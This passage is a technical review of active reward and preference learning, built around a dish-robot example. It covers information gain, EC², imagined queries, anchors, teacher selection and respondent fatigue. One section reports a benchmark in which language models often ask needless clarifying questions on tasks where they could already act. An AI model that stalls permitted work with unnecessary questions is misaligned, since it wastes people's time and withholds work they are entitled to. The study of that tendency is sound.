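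Results on other tasks were less consistent. On the driving task, the method was only slightly better than information gain. With neural networks and 1,400 simulated comparisons, it learned faster on average across a set of standard movement tasks, but on a few it did worse than choosing questions at random. Lindner and colleagues warn that a reward function learned for one environment may not be the best one to use in another. For example, cherries will matter if the robot can later take more than four steps.

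For the dish robot, this method would usually expose the gap. After two "fast" answers, a sample of ten hypotheses contains only fast ones 88% of the time. The candidate plans then differ only in the route, and comparing clips provides no information about the route, so every question scores 0. Under ordinary information gain, another speed question would still score 0.030 bits.

#### Choosing what counts as the same

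Designers don't always know which plans the robot will later have to choose between. Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, let them specify what it means for two reward functions to be similar enough. The designer supplies a function f that is high when two hypotheses agree in the ways that matter. The program then asks the question after which two random draws from the posterior should agree most:

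score(Q) = Σ E[ P(answer | h) × P(answer | h′) × f(h, h′) ] ÷ P(answer)

The sum is over the answers, and the expectation is over pairs of hypotheses drawn from the current beliefs. Because the formula uses only current beliefs, the program can use one set of samples for every candidate question, without drawing new ones for each imagined answer. It needs a planner only if f depends on the best plan.

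Let f be 1 if the best speed is the same under two hypotheses and 0 otherwise. After one "fast" answer, two hypotheses drawn from the posterior agree with a probability of 0.9² + 0.1² = 82%, and a second speed question raises this to 89% on average. The second question therefore counts as some progress under this score, although its one-step value of information is 0. If f instead compares routes past the child, agreement starts at 50% and stays there whatever the robot asks.

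Ellis and colleagues tested three versions of f, based on whether two reward functions predict similar answers, rank behaviours similarly, or differ only in ways that leave the best behaviour unchanged. In all their experiments, the program asked questions in one setting and used the learned reward in another. In one experiment, it learned a reward with a simulated Sawyer robot arm that fed a patient, then used that reward on a different arm. In another, it learned a standard of good writing from comments on a veterinary forum and applied it to comments about philosophy.

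Their versions beat ordinary information gain in each experiment, and they report improvements of up to 85% in learning rewards that transfer to new settings. The answers were simulated, with about 95% matching the true reward. In the writing experiment, the version with f based on predicted answers ended up better than the one with f based on rankings, even when they measured success by rankings. They suggest this may be because the method judges one question at a time.

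This method also depends on the designer knowing where the robot will work. Agreement about the child counts only if someone includes a child when writing f.

### Separating only the hypotheses that need different actions

A robot that chooses questions by information gain can ask many more than it needs to. Suppose the dish robot's owner has a favourite among 100 cups, each equally likely. Only cup 100 is fragile, and the robot just needs to know whether to wash her favourite by hand. It can ask whether a particular cup is her favourite, and she always answers correctly. Every first question has the same information gain, 0.08 bits, so the robot has no reason to start with cup 100. If it goes through the cups in order, it will need about 50 questions on average, although asking only about cup 100 would have settled the decision.

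Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, use this kind of example to argue that the learner should sort hypotheses into classes by the decision they require. Measuring information gain about the classes instead of the hypotheses would send the robot straight to cup 100. But they show that in some problems with n hypotheses, a learner that uses this rule, or one that chooses the question with the highest one-step value, asks on the order of n/log n times as many questions as necessary. This happens because some answers are useful only in combination, like the two "slow" answers that would change the dish robot's decision.

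Their alternative is equivalence class edge cutting, or EC². It works as follows:

1. Draw an edge between every two hypotheses that require different decisions. Its weight is the product of their probabilities.
2. An answer cuts an edge if it rules out the hypothesis at either end.
3. Ask the question that should cut the most weight per unit of cost, and repeat until no edges remain.

Each of the four hypotheses about the dish robot's owner requires a different combination of speed and route, so every pair is connected by an edge, making six edges. If she never made mistakes, a "fast" answer would rule out both slow hypotheses and cut five edges. The sixth connects the two fast hypotheses, which differ only about the child, and no question in the library can cut it.

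If the questions can separate all the classes, EC²'s expected cost is guaranteed to be at most 2 ln(1/p) + 1 times that of the best possible plan, where p is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 1,000 equally likely hypotheses, this factor is about 15. The bound is loose, but the other rules can do far worse. The guarantee holds because the weight of the cut edges is adaptively submodular, unlike information gain. Each round takes time proportional to the number of questions times the number of hypotheses, and the program doesn't have to compare every pair of hypotheses.

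Because people make mistakes, there may be no set of answers that cuts every edge, as *Near-optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Correlated and Noisy Tests* (2016) points out. Golovin and colleagues therefore change the goal. They group the possible complete sets of answers to all the available questions by the decision that would be best after seeing them. The learner then tries to reach that decision with as few questions as it can.

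This goal is reasonable, but it doesn't account for how much the remaining uncertainty can harm the robot's decisions. The dish robot takes the detour whatever the answers to the speed questions are, so the child has no effect on its choice. It can ask a near-optimal number of questions and still lose an average of 1 per trip. The guarantee compares it with a robot that has asked every question in the library, not with one that knows what she wants.

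For larger problems, Golovin and colleagues developed a faster approximation called EffECXtive and tested it on choices between gambles. Each question offered two lotteries that could lose $10, pay nothing or win $10, and the answers were used to identify which of four economic theories best described the person. In 1,000 simulations with the theories' parameters fixed, EffECXtive identified the right theory more accurately than information gain. Picking the question with the highest one-step value did significantly worse than picking at random. When the parameters were also uncertain, information gain did marginally better than EffECXtive. Golovin and colleagues then asked 11 people 30 questions each. Most people's choices best fitted the theory that people maximise their expected winnings, but this small study didn't compare the rules for selecting questions.

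EC² in this form puts each hypothesis in exactly one class, although more than one action is often good enough. In *Near Optimal Bayesian Active Learning for Decision Making*, Javdani, Chen and colleagues (2014) allow the decision regions to overlap. Their Hyperedge Cutting algorithm tries to confine the remaining hypotheses to a single region, and they prove that it is competitive with the best plan, which would take too long to compute. If the dish robot's owner would accept even an unnecessary detour, the detour's region contains all the hypotheses about the child, and the robot can stop asking without finding out whether she minds.

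### Assistants that ask when they could act

Language models often fail to recognize when they can stop asking questions. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, test for this with three rules. If some action is acceptable under every possible completion of the person's preferences, the model should take it. If each completion has an acceptable action but no single action is acceptable under all of them, the model should ask the question that decides between them. If the request is impossible, it should propose the least disruptive permitted change to the constraints.

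Suppose a group is choosing an apartment and hasn't said which of two options one member prefers. If the same apartment is best under both orderings, the assistant can recommend it without asking. This shared-action test is stricter than value of information about when to skip a question. If one action is best under every hypothesis, no question can have any value. But an assistant using the test may ask even when the answer would hardly matter, because the test doesn't account for how likely each hypothesis is or how much is at stake.

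Li and colleagues built 4,320 tasks about apartments, meeting times, the allocation of objects and the matching of people into stable pairs. The tasks come in matched pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but the correct decision is to act in one task and to ask a question or change the constraints in the other. A program determines the correct decision by computing the exact solution, so the scores don't depend on another model's judgment.

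OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra made the right decision in 92.6% of the tasks. Of its 321 incorrect or unparseable decisions, 303 came in tasks where it could already have acted, an error rate of 14% on those tasks compared with less than 1% on the others. Claude Sonnet 5 had the same weakness, with 468 of its 551 errors on tasks that called for action. A model that recognises nearly every necessary question may be asking too readily, and a test containing only ambiguous requests would not reveal this.

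Part of the problem comes from the wording of the prompt. On a subset of 2,160 tasks, describing the required answer more explicitly raised Astra's accuracy from 92.6% to 94.6%. Also asking for evidence, such as the action it would take under each possible preference, raised it to 97.6%. The same two changes raised Claude's accuracy from 85.7% to 90.6% and then to 94.2%. The request for evidence may have helped because writing down the best action for each possible preference is close to carrying out the shared-action test by hand. Adding a general reminder about when to intervene made little further difference.

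The tasks are simpler than real requests. In the preference tasks, one comparison is missing, it has two possible answers, and the model can always ask about it. Li and colleagues would also have the dish robot ask about the child, because neither route is best under both hypotheses, but the robot has no clips to ask with.

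## Changing the questions so that answers differ

Residual uncertainty is relative to a question set. The dish robot can't learn whether its owner minds about the child because its library has no clip with a child in it, but somebody could add one. A designer can check in advance whether a new question would help:

1. Take two answer-equivalent hypotheses that both still have some probability.
2. Work out the best action under each. If one action is best under both, there is no need to separate them.
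3. Otherwise, look for a query, real or imagined, to which they predict different answers.
4. Check that the person could understand and answer it.

The best route differs between the two hypotheses under which the owner wants speed, so they pass step 2. A pair of clips showing the detour and the direct route, with a sleeping child in both, passes step 3. Once that pair is in the library, it has positive information gain, and the usual selection rule can select it.

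Skalse and colleagues prove that anything computed from a source of data inherits its ambiguity, so more elaborate analysis of the old answers cannot replace changing the questions. They also rank sources by ambiguity, counting source A as no more ambiguous than source B if A separates every pair of reward functions that B separates. By this measure, a bigger library can easily be just as ambiguous as a smaller one. For example, a thousand new clips of empty rooms would not help the dish robot.

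### Imagined scenes

A robot can find out whether a parent minds it brushing past a sleeping child by showing the parent a simulation or describing the scene in words. Nobody should film this with a real child to find out.

*Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) automates the search for such scenes. Its example is the trolley problem, in which a train conductor can divert a train from one group of people towards another. Suppose one hypothesis is that the conductor should minimise the number of people harmed, and the other is that the conductor should never divert harm onto someone who was safe. Under both, the conductor should divert the train onto an empty track, and should stay on course if fewer people are on the current track. The hypotheses give different answers only when more people are on the current track and the other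 track isn't empty. That scene hardly ever occurs, so the program has to generate it.

Their method, ReQueST, works like this:

1. Record behaviour in the training environment, and train a model that predicts what happens next and how plausible a clip is.
2. Construct clips that score highly on one of four goals: disagreement within an ensemble of reward models, high predicted reward, low predicted reward, or novelty. The high-reward clips expose behaviour that the reward model wrongly favours, and the low-reward clips test its idea of danger.
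3. Have the person label each step as good, unsafe or neutral, retrain the reward models, and repeat.

In one test, an agent had to reach a goal and avoid a trap, starting far from the trap in training but close to it in the final test. Methods that asked only about behaviour in the training environment never learned to recognise the trap, and their agents failed 75% of the time. ReQueST learned to recognise every unsafe position without the agent visiting one, and its agent never entered the trap. The test used simulated users, and Reddy and colleagues designed it so that methods would need to ask about imagined behaviour.

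An imagined clip can be informative but incomprehensible. ReQueST therefore maximises

usefulness of the clip + λ × log(plausibility of the clip)

where a larger λ means more realistic clips. The best setting varied. The trap task needed λ = 0, a handwriting task did best with an intermediate value, and a car-racing game did best when the clips had to obey the learned model of the game exactly. The racing game was much the same in training and testing, so strange scenes had little to add.

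The learned model also limits which situations the program can generate. In the handwriting task, the training environment contained only the digits 5 to 9, but Reddy and colleagues trained the image generator on all ten digits. A generator trained only on the dish robot's recordings would have no examples of children, so the designer would have to supply one.

People can judge imagined clips in at least one fairly complex setting. *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022) applied ReQueST to collecting objects in a 3D world. Building the simulator took 160 person-hours of safe exploration, and the feedback on rewards took another 10. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer unsafe events than with a traditional reinforcement learning algorithm. That comparison is good evidence about safety, but it doesn't measure how accurately people answered.

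### How reliable the answer has to be

Suppose the dish robot shows its owner clips of the imagined detour and the imagined direct route. Before the question, it puts the probability that she minds about the child at 50%, so it takes the detour, for a payoff of −2. If she picks the detour clip, it keeps taking the detour. If she picks the direct route and her answers are 90% accurate, the probability that she minds falls to 10%. The direct route then has an expected payoff of −1, and the robot switches to it. The two answers are equally likely, so the expected payoff after the question is 0.5 × (−2) + 0.5 × (−1) = −1.5. The question therefore raises the expected payoff by 0.5, while certainty would raise it by 1.

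If her answers are only 80% accurate, there is still a 20% chance that she minds after she picks the direct route. At 20% the two routes are equally good, so her answer gains the robot nothing.

| Accuracy | Information gain of one answer (bits) | Value of one answer | Value of two independent answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.12 | 0 | 0.13 |
| 80% | 0.28 | 0 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.77 |
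| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A robot using a one-step rule based on value would therefore never ask an owner who is 80% accurate, although two answers from her are worth almost as much as one from an owner who is 90% accurate. The two answers have to be independent. If she misreads a drawing once, she will probably misread it again, so the robot should show her two different scenes.

The 80% threshold also depends on the starting belief. If the robot starts with a 20% probability that she minds, one answer at 80% accuracy is worth 0.96, because the robot is undecided between the routes and either answer can settle the choice.

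An owner who is 90% accurate about familiar clips may be less accurate about a cartoon of her own child. Suppose the robot assumes 90%, but the true figure is 70%. When she picks the direct route, the robot takes it, but there is still a 30% chance that she minds, so the true expected payoff is −3. Averaged over both answers, the robot gets −2.5 per trip, worse than the −2 it would have got without asking. Asking can therefore do harm if the robot's calculation is wrong, even though that calculation never gives a question negative value. It is safer to assume low accuracy for unfamiliar scenes until several of them have produced consistent answers.

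### New environments

Another way to separate hypotheses is to change the environment and watch what someone does. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study this for inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function from behaviour. They distinguish two reasons behaviour can fail to reveal the reward. Representational unidentifiability remains in every possible environment, and is like not knowing whether someone counts in dollars or cents. Experimental unidentifiability arises when a particular environment doesn't separate the hypotheses, so a different environment might.

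Their example is a maze in which an agent always takes the shortest path to square x. This could mean that only x is valuable, or that square y also has some value and the agent passes through it when it lies on a shortest path. Moving the walls can show that y has value. In another maze, where x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent settles for y, which indicates how much y is worth relative to x.

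If the experimenter can build any environment at all, the following procedure recovers the rewards:

1. Pair up the squares and let the agent choose between the two squares in each pair. Keep the winners and repeat until only the best square is left. Find the worst square in the same way.
2. For every other square, offer the agent a choice between staying there and a gamble that leads to the worst square with probability α and to the best square otherwise.
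3. Raise α if the agent gambles and lower it if the agent stays, halving the range each time. The α at which the agent is indifferent gives the value of the square.

The number of environments grows only with log(d/ε), where d is the number of squares and ε is the permitted error. For 100 squares and an error of 0.01, about 21 are enough. But each environment reveals the agent's choice in every square at once, and the agent never makes a mistake. A robot that had to ask its owner about the gambles one at a time would need almost 700 questions.

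A few gambles can still be very useful. In the earlier example, comparing outcomes could not show whether a win was worth 11 or 9, so it could not show whether the robot should risk losing 10. If the owner makes no mistakes, asking her to choose between the safe outcome and the gamble itself separates the two hypotheses with one answer. With Bradley–Terry noise on the expected rewards, it takes about 25 answers, while comparing outcomes would take many thousands.

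Amin and Singh also tested a weaker experimenter who could only move walls on a 10-by-10 grid. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth 0. The program chose each maze to eliminate as many of the remaining reward functions as possible in the worst case. This is a form of volume removal, but it works here because the agent always acts optimally, so the program eliminates only incorrect reward functions. After 25 mazes, the largest error for any square averaged 0.27, compared with 0.97 for the better of two random methods. With a single maze, the error stayed above 5 even for the best of many mazes and settings.

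A robot that interacts with a person still needs varied environments. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the problem persists when the two cooperate to resolve the robot's uncertainty in only one environment. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes a method by He and Dragan in which a designer writes a provisional reward function, a program finds an unusual environment where the function fails, and the designer revises the function. If the function rewarded only speed, the program might show the dish robot racing past a child's bed.

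The dish robot could also watch its owner carry plates past the sleeping child. It could learn something about the child from her route that it cannot learn from any clip in the library. However, she may trust herself more than the robot to pass the child, so a direct route would be weak evidence that she wants the robot to take it too.

### Fixed standards beside comparisons

Sometimes the answers cannot tell hypotheses apart because of the form of the question rather than the scene. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. Asking whether an option meets a fixed standard, or anchor, solves this problem.

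With two anchors, a short calculation from *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* gives both the average reward of a response and the spread of people's opinions about it. Let τ₁ and τ₂ be the two standards. Convert the share of people who say that the response clears each one into a position on the bell curve, z₁ and z₂. Then

spread = (τ₂ − τ₁) ÷ (z₁ − z₂)

average = τ₁ + spread × z₁

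Suppose "acceptable" is at 0 and "good" is at 1. If 84% of people call a response acceptable and 50% call it good, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the average and the spread are both 1. If the shares for a second response are 69% and 50%, its average is also 1 but its spread is 2. Comparing the two responses directly would give a 50:50 split, which wouldn't reveal the average or the spread of either one.

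An anchor could also resolve the dish robot's uncertainty about a constant added to every step. Clip X had a total reward of −7 under one hypothesis and 13 under the other. If the designer assigns a total reward of 0 to not running the robot, asking whether clip X was better than not running it separates the two hypotheses.

The calculation assumes that the standards stay where the designer put them. If one person's idea of "acceptable" is 10 points higher than another's, and the first person also scores everything 10 points higher, both give the same answers. The experiments don't show how steady people's standards are, because the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges. Anchors also don't help with the child, because the owner would rate a clip of an empty room the same way whether or not she minds.

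### Asking someone else

A different respondent's answers can separate hypotheses that the first respondent's can't, and sometimes the less reliable person is the better choice. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (Barnett, Freedman and colleagues, 2023) studies a learner that chooses which teacher to ask. Each teacher has a known reliability β, which multiplies the reward gap in the Bradley–Terry formula.

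This table compares a careless teacher (β = 1) with a careful one (β = 4). In each row, the learner starts by considering two possible reward gaps equally likely.

| What the learner wants to know | Gain from the careless teacher (bits) | Gain from the careful teacher (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Which option is better (gap of 2 or −2) | 0.47 | 1.00 |
| How much better it is (gap of 1 or 3) | 0.07 | 0.01 |

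In the second row, the careful teacher makes too few mistakes to reveal the size of the gap. Carelessness helps only up to a point, because a teacher with β = 0 answers at random.

In a simulation of restaurant recommendations, the learner could choose among 21 teachers with β between 0 and 4. It did better when it chose the teacher expected to improve its estimate most than when it always asked the most reliable teacher, chose at random, or always asked a teacher with β = 1. With this strategy, it began with more reliable teachers and moved to less reliable ones as it became more certain which restaurants were better.

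Barnett and colleagues assume that the learner knows every β and that all the teachers want the same thing. The second assumption is doubtful in a household, where one parent may mind about the child and the other may not. Barnett and colleagues also prove that the learner eventually finds the true rewards, but this requires pairs that differ along every feature. If every restaurant on the list were vegan, no teacher could reveal how much vegan food matters.

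### Aiming questions at what earlier teaching missed

Merker and colleagues address cases where the library already contains the right questions but the learner's prior steers it away from them. Someone demonstrating how to carry a mug of coffee may keep it away from the laptop but ignore how close it comes to a person. Standard methods treat this inattention as evidence that the distance to the person doesn't matter, so the robot has to use its first questions to correct that mistake.

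Their method starts by sorting the features into well taught, poorly taught and irrelevant. It detects poor teaching from the variation in the demonstrations, and asks a language model ten times whether each feature matters for the task. It then edits the prior:

- For well-taught features, it keeps what the demonstrations suggested.
- For poorly taught features, it makes the prior flat, so that only the answers to queries can determine their weights.
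- For irrelevant features, it holds the weights near zero, more tightly the more often the language model called the feature irrelevant.

Most of the uncertainty now lies in the poorly taught features, so ordinary information gain selects questions about them. The robot can also explain what it is unsure about and ask the person to focus on that feature. The answer model then leaves out all other features, so comparing two motions that have the same value for the targeted feature yields no information.

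#### Simulations

The simulated tests used two tabletop scenes, with one or two features poorly taught, in 20 configurations. Averaged over all of them, the edited prior improved the reward of the robot's chosen motions by 13.0% over the standard method after five questions and by 11.3% after ten. These averages are a better guide to what a user could expect than the largest improvement, 30.8%, which came after four questions in one configuration where the poorly taught features were the distance to a person and whether a utensil pointed at them.

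Editing the prior also worked better than keeping the misleading prior and choosing questions about the poorly taught features. Removing the robot's wrong inferences therefore matters, as well as choosing the right questions.

In simulations with one poorly taught feature, performance with explanations peaked after a few questions and then declined. The robot learned about that feature from the answers, but not how to balance it against the others. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's focus as the robot learns, but they haven't tested this.

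#### The user study

Twelve participants each worked under four conditions, with and without the edited prior and with and without explanations. In each condition they answered ten questions about a mug-carrying robot that had been badly taught about the laptop and ten about one badly taught about the person, for a total of 80 answers per participant. The robot updated its beliefs after every answer.

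Both the edited prior and the explanations improved the learned reward (p < 0.001 for each), and each helped more when combined with the other (p = 0.002 for the interaction). Used alone, they helped about equally. Explanations also made the questions easier to answer (p = 0.002) and their purpose clearer (p = 0.026). Average workload, on a scale from 0 to 100, was about 17 with explanations and 25 without. The edited prior had no effect on workload.

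Participants didn't feel significantly better able to express what the robot needed to learn, and their rankings of the four conditions showed no significant preference. One said teaching the robot was easier when they knew what it was unclear about. Another preferred to balance the features without being told where to look.

The effects are large for such a small study, but the setting was favourable. A simulated demonstrator supplied the poor teaching, and the robot was told exactly which features were affected. Participants also received four stated goals, such as keeping the mug upright, and saw three good motions before they began. The study shows that people can convey a given goal more efficiently this way. It doesn't test whether the robot can identify the affected features itself, or how well people convey preferences they have never put into words.

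A further test, with a robot arm carrying a knife, shows that much still depends on the library of motions. When the demonstrations had neglected a cat, the standard method took the knife closer to it after ten simulated answers than the new method did. When they had neglected the direction of the blade, all the methods, including random questioning, performed similarly. The library had plenty of motions with different blade directions but few that stayed clear of both the cat and the stove.

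A flat prior would at least replace the dish robot's unsupported assumption about the child with 50:50 odds. The robot could then tell its owner to focus on the child, but if it still used the old library, both clips it showed her would be of an empty room.

### What new questions leave unresolved

Adding a source of answers separates two hypotheses only if they predict different answers from that source. If they predict the same answers from every available source, combining the sources won't separate them.

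The units of reward are a harmless example. Amin and Singh prove that multiplying every reward by a positive number, or adding the same constant to the reward in every state, leaves the best behaviour unchanged in all of their environments. Their agent never finishes its task, so the constant can't give it a reason to delay, as it could with the dish robot. Reversed answers are a harmful example. An owner who misreads the instructions and picks the clip she likes less will make the same mistake with imagined scenes, and perhaps with ratings. Watching her carry the plates herself could expose the error if she acts on her real preferences.

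Suppose instead that the owner doesn't mind the robot passing close to the child, but believes that a good parent should mind. She picks the detour in every clip, calls the direct route unacceptable, and takes the long way round whenever the robot is watching. She would do the same if she did mind. To tell the two hypotheses apart, the robot would need an assumption about why she answers as she does, because asking her for the reason would only produce another answer that fits both.

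## What questions cost the person answering

The dish robot could learn what it needs to know by showing its owner a clip of the detour past a sleeping child, but she has to stop what she is doing to watch it. The time this takes is the easiest burden to measure. She also has to think about her answer and then find her place again in whatever the robot interrupted. If the robot asks too often, she may become irritated and start ignoring it. As she tires, her answers may also get less accurate, which hurts her later when the robot acts on them.

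### Fatigue in surveys

Transport researchers have worried about tired respondents for decades. They rely on stated-choice surveys, in which people repeatedly choose between imaginary journeys with different prices and travel times. To track accuracy, they estimate a scale that multiplies every reward gap, as a teacher's reliability β does. A lower scale means less accurate answers.

Bradley and Daly (1992), in *Uses of the Logit Scaling Approach in Stated Preference Analysis*, analysed a survey for the Dutch railways in which 234 people made 2,929 choices between train services. The table shows the scale relative to the second answer because the first question was an easy warm-up. The last two columns apply the same decline to a dish-robot owner who starts at 90% accuracy and gets an evenly balanced question each time.

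| Answer | Scale | Owner's accuracy | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 1.00 | 90% | 0.53 |
| 5th | 0.74 | 83% | 0.35 |
| 10th | 0.63 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 12th | 0.37 | 69% | 0.11 |
| 15th and later | 0.24 | 63% | 0.05 |

The decline wasn't smooth (the scale was back up to 0.59 for the 14th answer), but Bradley and Daly advised against asking for more than about ten comparisons in one experiment. Their 1994 journal article on this work became the standard reference for keeping surveys short.

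Tiredness may not explain all of the decline. The survey program stopped as soon as it could infer a person's full ranking of the options, so the last answers came only from people whose ranking was still unclear. Those people may have been less consistent from the start. Bradley and Daly checked their method by replacing the real answers with simulated ones of constant accuracy, and the decline disappeared. But their simulated travellers all had the same tastes and accuracy, so this check couldn't detect a difference between people who finished early and those who finished late.

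Twenty years after the conference paper, Daly helped re-examine the question in *Not bored yet* (Hess, Hensher and Daly, 2012), which analysed five surveys from four countries. Each person made 8 to 16 choices in random order, and no survey showed a consistent decline. In one sample of 1,110 drivers from Atlanta, the scale rose to 1.23 by the eighth choice, which would raise the accuracy of the dish robot's owner from 90% to 94%. A model that let people's tastes differ showed no clear rise, but no sign of fatigue either. Hess and colleagues suggest that the Dutch respondents may have got bored because the same options kept coming back.

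#### Practice comes first

Several studies that Hess and colleagues reviewed found that answers improved before they got worse. The improvement lasted for about six choices in one study and nine in another, and in a third it was the main trend over the first ten of 16. Others found no trend, and in one 16-question experiment the last answer was the most reliable.

The first answer can be especially poor. Among 1,725 Danish non-commuters, so many people chose the journey on the left in their first question that travel time had no statistically significant effect on the choice. The habit weakened quickly from the second question onwards. This is a problem for active learning, because the first question usually has the highest calculated gain but is asked when the respondent is still working out how to answer. A warm-up question with an obvious answer, like the one in the Dutch survey, would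 be an easy precaution.

#### Where and how long people answer

Savage and Waldman (2008), in *Learning and fatigue during choice experiments*, gave people a series of choices about high-speed internet service, some by post and some online. The postal answers stayed consistent, but the quality of the online answers declined. Hess and colleagues saw no obvious link across their own surveys between how people were questioned and changes in accuracy. Ten questions is therefore a reasonable starting guess, but a designer should still measure what happens with the actual product.

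Much longer sessions do make answers less complete. Jeong, Aggarwal and colleagues, in *Exhaustive or Exhausting? Evidence on Respondent Fatigue in Long Surveys*, randomised the order of questions in household interviews that took two to three hours. An extra hour made people 10 to 64% more likely to skip a question. It also lowered the total food spending people reported by 25%, because they left items out.

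These were questions of fact, so the percentages don't carry over to preferences. Skipping lowered average spending, whereas random mistakes would have left it about the same. A tired person who always clicks the left-hand clip, or always presses "about equal", would similarly push a learner's estimates in a particular direction.

None of these studies shows how quickly people tire when they compare long chatbot responses for a whole working day. Each comparison requires reading two texts, so a limit taken from studies of train journeys could be much too high. But paid annotators get far more practice than survey respondents.

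### What people think of a robot that asks

Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, had 24 people teach simple concepts to a humanoid robot called Simon. To teach it "house", for example, they had to convey that a pink triangle goes on top of a square, using coloured paper shapes. Simon behaved in one of four ways:

- It never asked anything.
- It asked for a particular example after every example the teacher gave.
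- It asked only after an example that taught it nothing, or once more than 80% of the possible examples would teach it nothing.
- It asked only when the teacher invited a question.

Participants preferred all three kinds of questioning to silence, and the robot learned more accurately when it asked questions. Only six of the 24 participants taught the concept precisely when the robot was silent. So being asked a question isn't purely a burden. People found the robot more intelligent and engaging when it asked, and its questions reminded them of cases they had forgotten.

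The constant questions did reduce the teachers' sense of control. On a scale from 1 (the teacher has complete control) to 7 (Simon does), they rated this mode 4.46 on average, significantly higher than any other mode. Some complained of being bombarded, or of playing only a minor part in the teaching. When they had to choose between a robot that decided when to ask and one that waited for an invitation, two-thirds chose the one that waited.

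The experiment has two weaknesses as a comparison of modes. Everyone taught the silent robot first, so practice may account for some of the later improvement. Each mode was also paired with its own concept, and many participants seem to have judged a mode's ease by how intuitive they found its concept.

Teachers answered a larger share of Simon's questions when the robot asked constantly than when it asked less often, the opposite of what Cakmak and colleagues had expected. One likely reason is that more of the occasional questions were useless. Some teachers suspected this, tested Simon on the example it had just requested, and found that it already knew the answer. Cakmak and colleagues warn that such questions can make people less confident that answering is worthwhile. If the dish robot asked a tenth question about speed, it would waste its owner's time and might make her less willing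 to answer a later question about the child.

The questions did not save time either. Teachers tended to continue after Simon had learned the concept, because they couldn't tell that it had.

The order of questions also affects the effort. Questions chosen for high information gain may be unrelated to one another, so the person has to keep switching her attention. Racca, Oulasvirta and Kyrki (2019), in *Teacher-Aware Active Robot Learning*, argue that this can slow people down or cause mistakes. In a study with 26 people and a small humanoid robot, they compared three strategies: asking about whatever the robot was most uncertain of, keeping the teacher's workload low by attending to the flow of the questions, and a hybrid of the two. They judged the hybrid a good compromise between learning and workload. The dish robot might, for example, ask its questions about speed together before moving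 on to routes.

### Fatigue raises the price and lowers the yield

Suppose the owner takes 15 seconds to answer when she is fresh and slows down as she becomes less accurate. Each answer then takes longer, and the robot learns less from it. The last column shows the time per answer divided by the information gain of an evenly balanced question.

| Accuracy | Time per answer | Information gain (bits) | Time per bit |
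|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 15 seconds | 0.531 | 28 seconds |
| 80% | 20 seconds | 0.278 | 72 seconds |
| 70% | 25 seconds | 0.119 | 3.5 minutes |
| 60% | 30 seconds | 0.029 | 17 minutes |

From the top row to the bottom, the time per answer doubles but the information per answer falls by a factor of 18, so each bit takes about 37 times as long. A tired person might instead click through faster, but even at 5 seconds per answer, a bit would take almost three minutes at 60% accuracy.

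As accuracy drops, an answer's value to the robot's decision can fall faster than its information gain. For a single question about the child, the drop from 90% to 80% accuracy halved the information gain but left the answer with no value to the decision.

### Writing the costs down

A designer can represent these costs in several ways. The simplest is a fixed cost K for interrupting her at all, plus a cost c for each question. If she gets more irritated as the questions continue, each one can cost d more than the one before it. A session of n questions then costs

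K + c × n + d × n(n − 1) ÷ 2

Asking several questions together spreads the fixed burden of an interruption over more answers, but each added question is more tiring than the last. Dividing the formula by n gives the average burden per question, which is lowest when n is about √(2K/d). Suppose an interruption is equivalent to 60 seconds of her time, each question takes 15 seconds, and each feels 2 seconds longer than the last. The best session then has eight questions, at an average of 29.5 seconds each. The average would be 75 seconds if she were asked one question at a time, and 37 if she were asked 20 in one sitting. This assumes a break fully restores her patience.

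Falling accuracy belongs in the answer model instead. Hess and colleagues multiply the reward gap by a separate scale for each position in the survey, and a learner can do the same:

P(she picks A) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−sₙ × (R(A) − R(B))))

Here sₙ is the scale for the nth question. It can rise at first, as she gets used to the task, and fall later as she tires, which lowers the information gain. If the designer also adds a penalty for late questions, it should cover only her growing effort and irritation, since the formula already accounts for her lost accuracy.

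Perrault and Boutilier (2019), in *Experiential Preference Elicitation for Autonomous Heating and Cooling Systems*, assume that questions are easier to answer, and the answers more accurate, the closer the questions are to the person's recent experience. Someone sitting in a room at 23 degrees can easily say whether she would accept 24, but would find the same question harder in another season. The system may have to change the temperature so that it can ask a better question, so it has to plan its actions and questions together. In tests with a mixture of real and synthetic data, their method earned more reward than several simpler ones.

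The dish robot could use the same idea by asking about speed just after a delivery, while its owner still remembers how fast the robot moved.

### How many bits is a minute worth?

Bıyık and colleagues include cost by subtracting it from the information gain:

score(Q) = gain(Q) − c(Q)

They suggest that c(Q) could reflect the time an answer takes, how many similar questions the person has already seen, or how easy the question is to interpret. To subtract her time in minutes from a gain in bits, the designer first has to decide how many bits the robot must learn to justify a minute of her time.

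This choice matters a lot. Suppose each question takes 15 seconds and she keeps answering "fast", so the first three speed questions have gains of 0.531, 0.211 and 0.030 bits.

| Bits required per minute | Cost of a question (bits) | Speed questions worth their cost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 3 |

Information theory gives no reason to prefer one row to another. No single exchange rate for bits would be right anyway, because at the start the bit about speed is worth 5 units of payoff and the bit about the child is worth only 1.

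The comparison is easier in units of payoff. The detour lowers her payoff by 2 points. If that is only because she waits 12 seconds longer for the dishes, a point is worth 6 seconds of her time, and a 15-second question takes away 2.5 points. The first speed question adds 4 points per trip, so it makes up for her time on the first delivery. One question about the child, at 90% accuracy, has the same information gain but adds only 0.5 points per trip, so it takes five deliveries to break even. A robot that carries dishes three times a day makes five deliveries within two days, but a robot on loan for a single dinner shouldn't ask about the child. Information gain is the same for both robots because it doesn't depend on how often the robot will use the answer.

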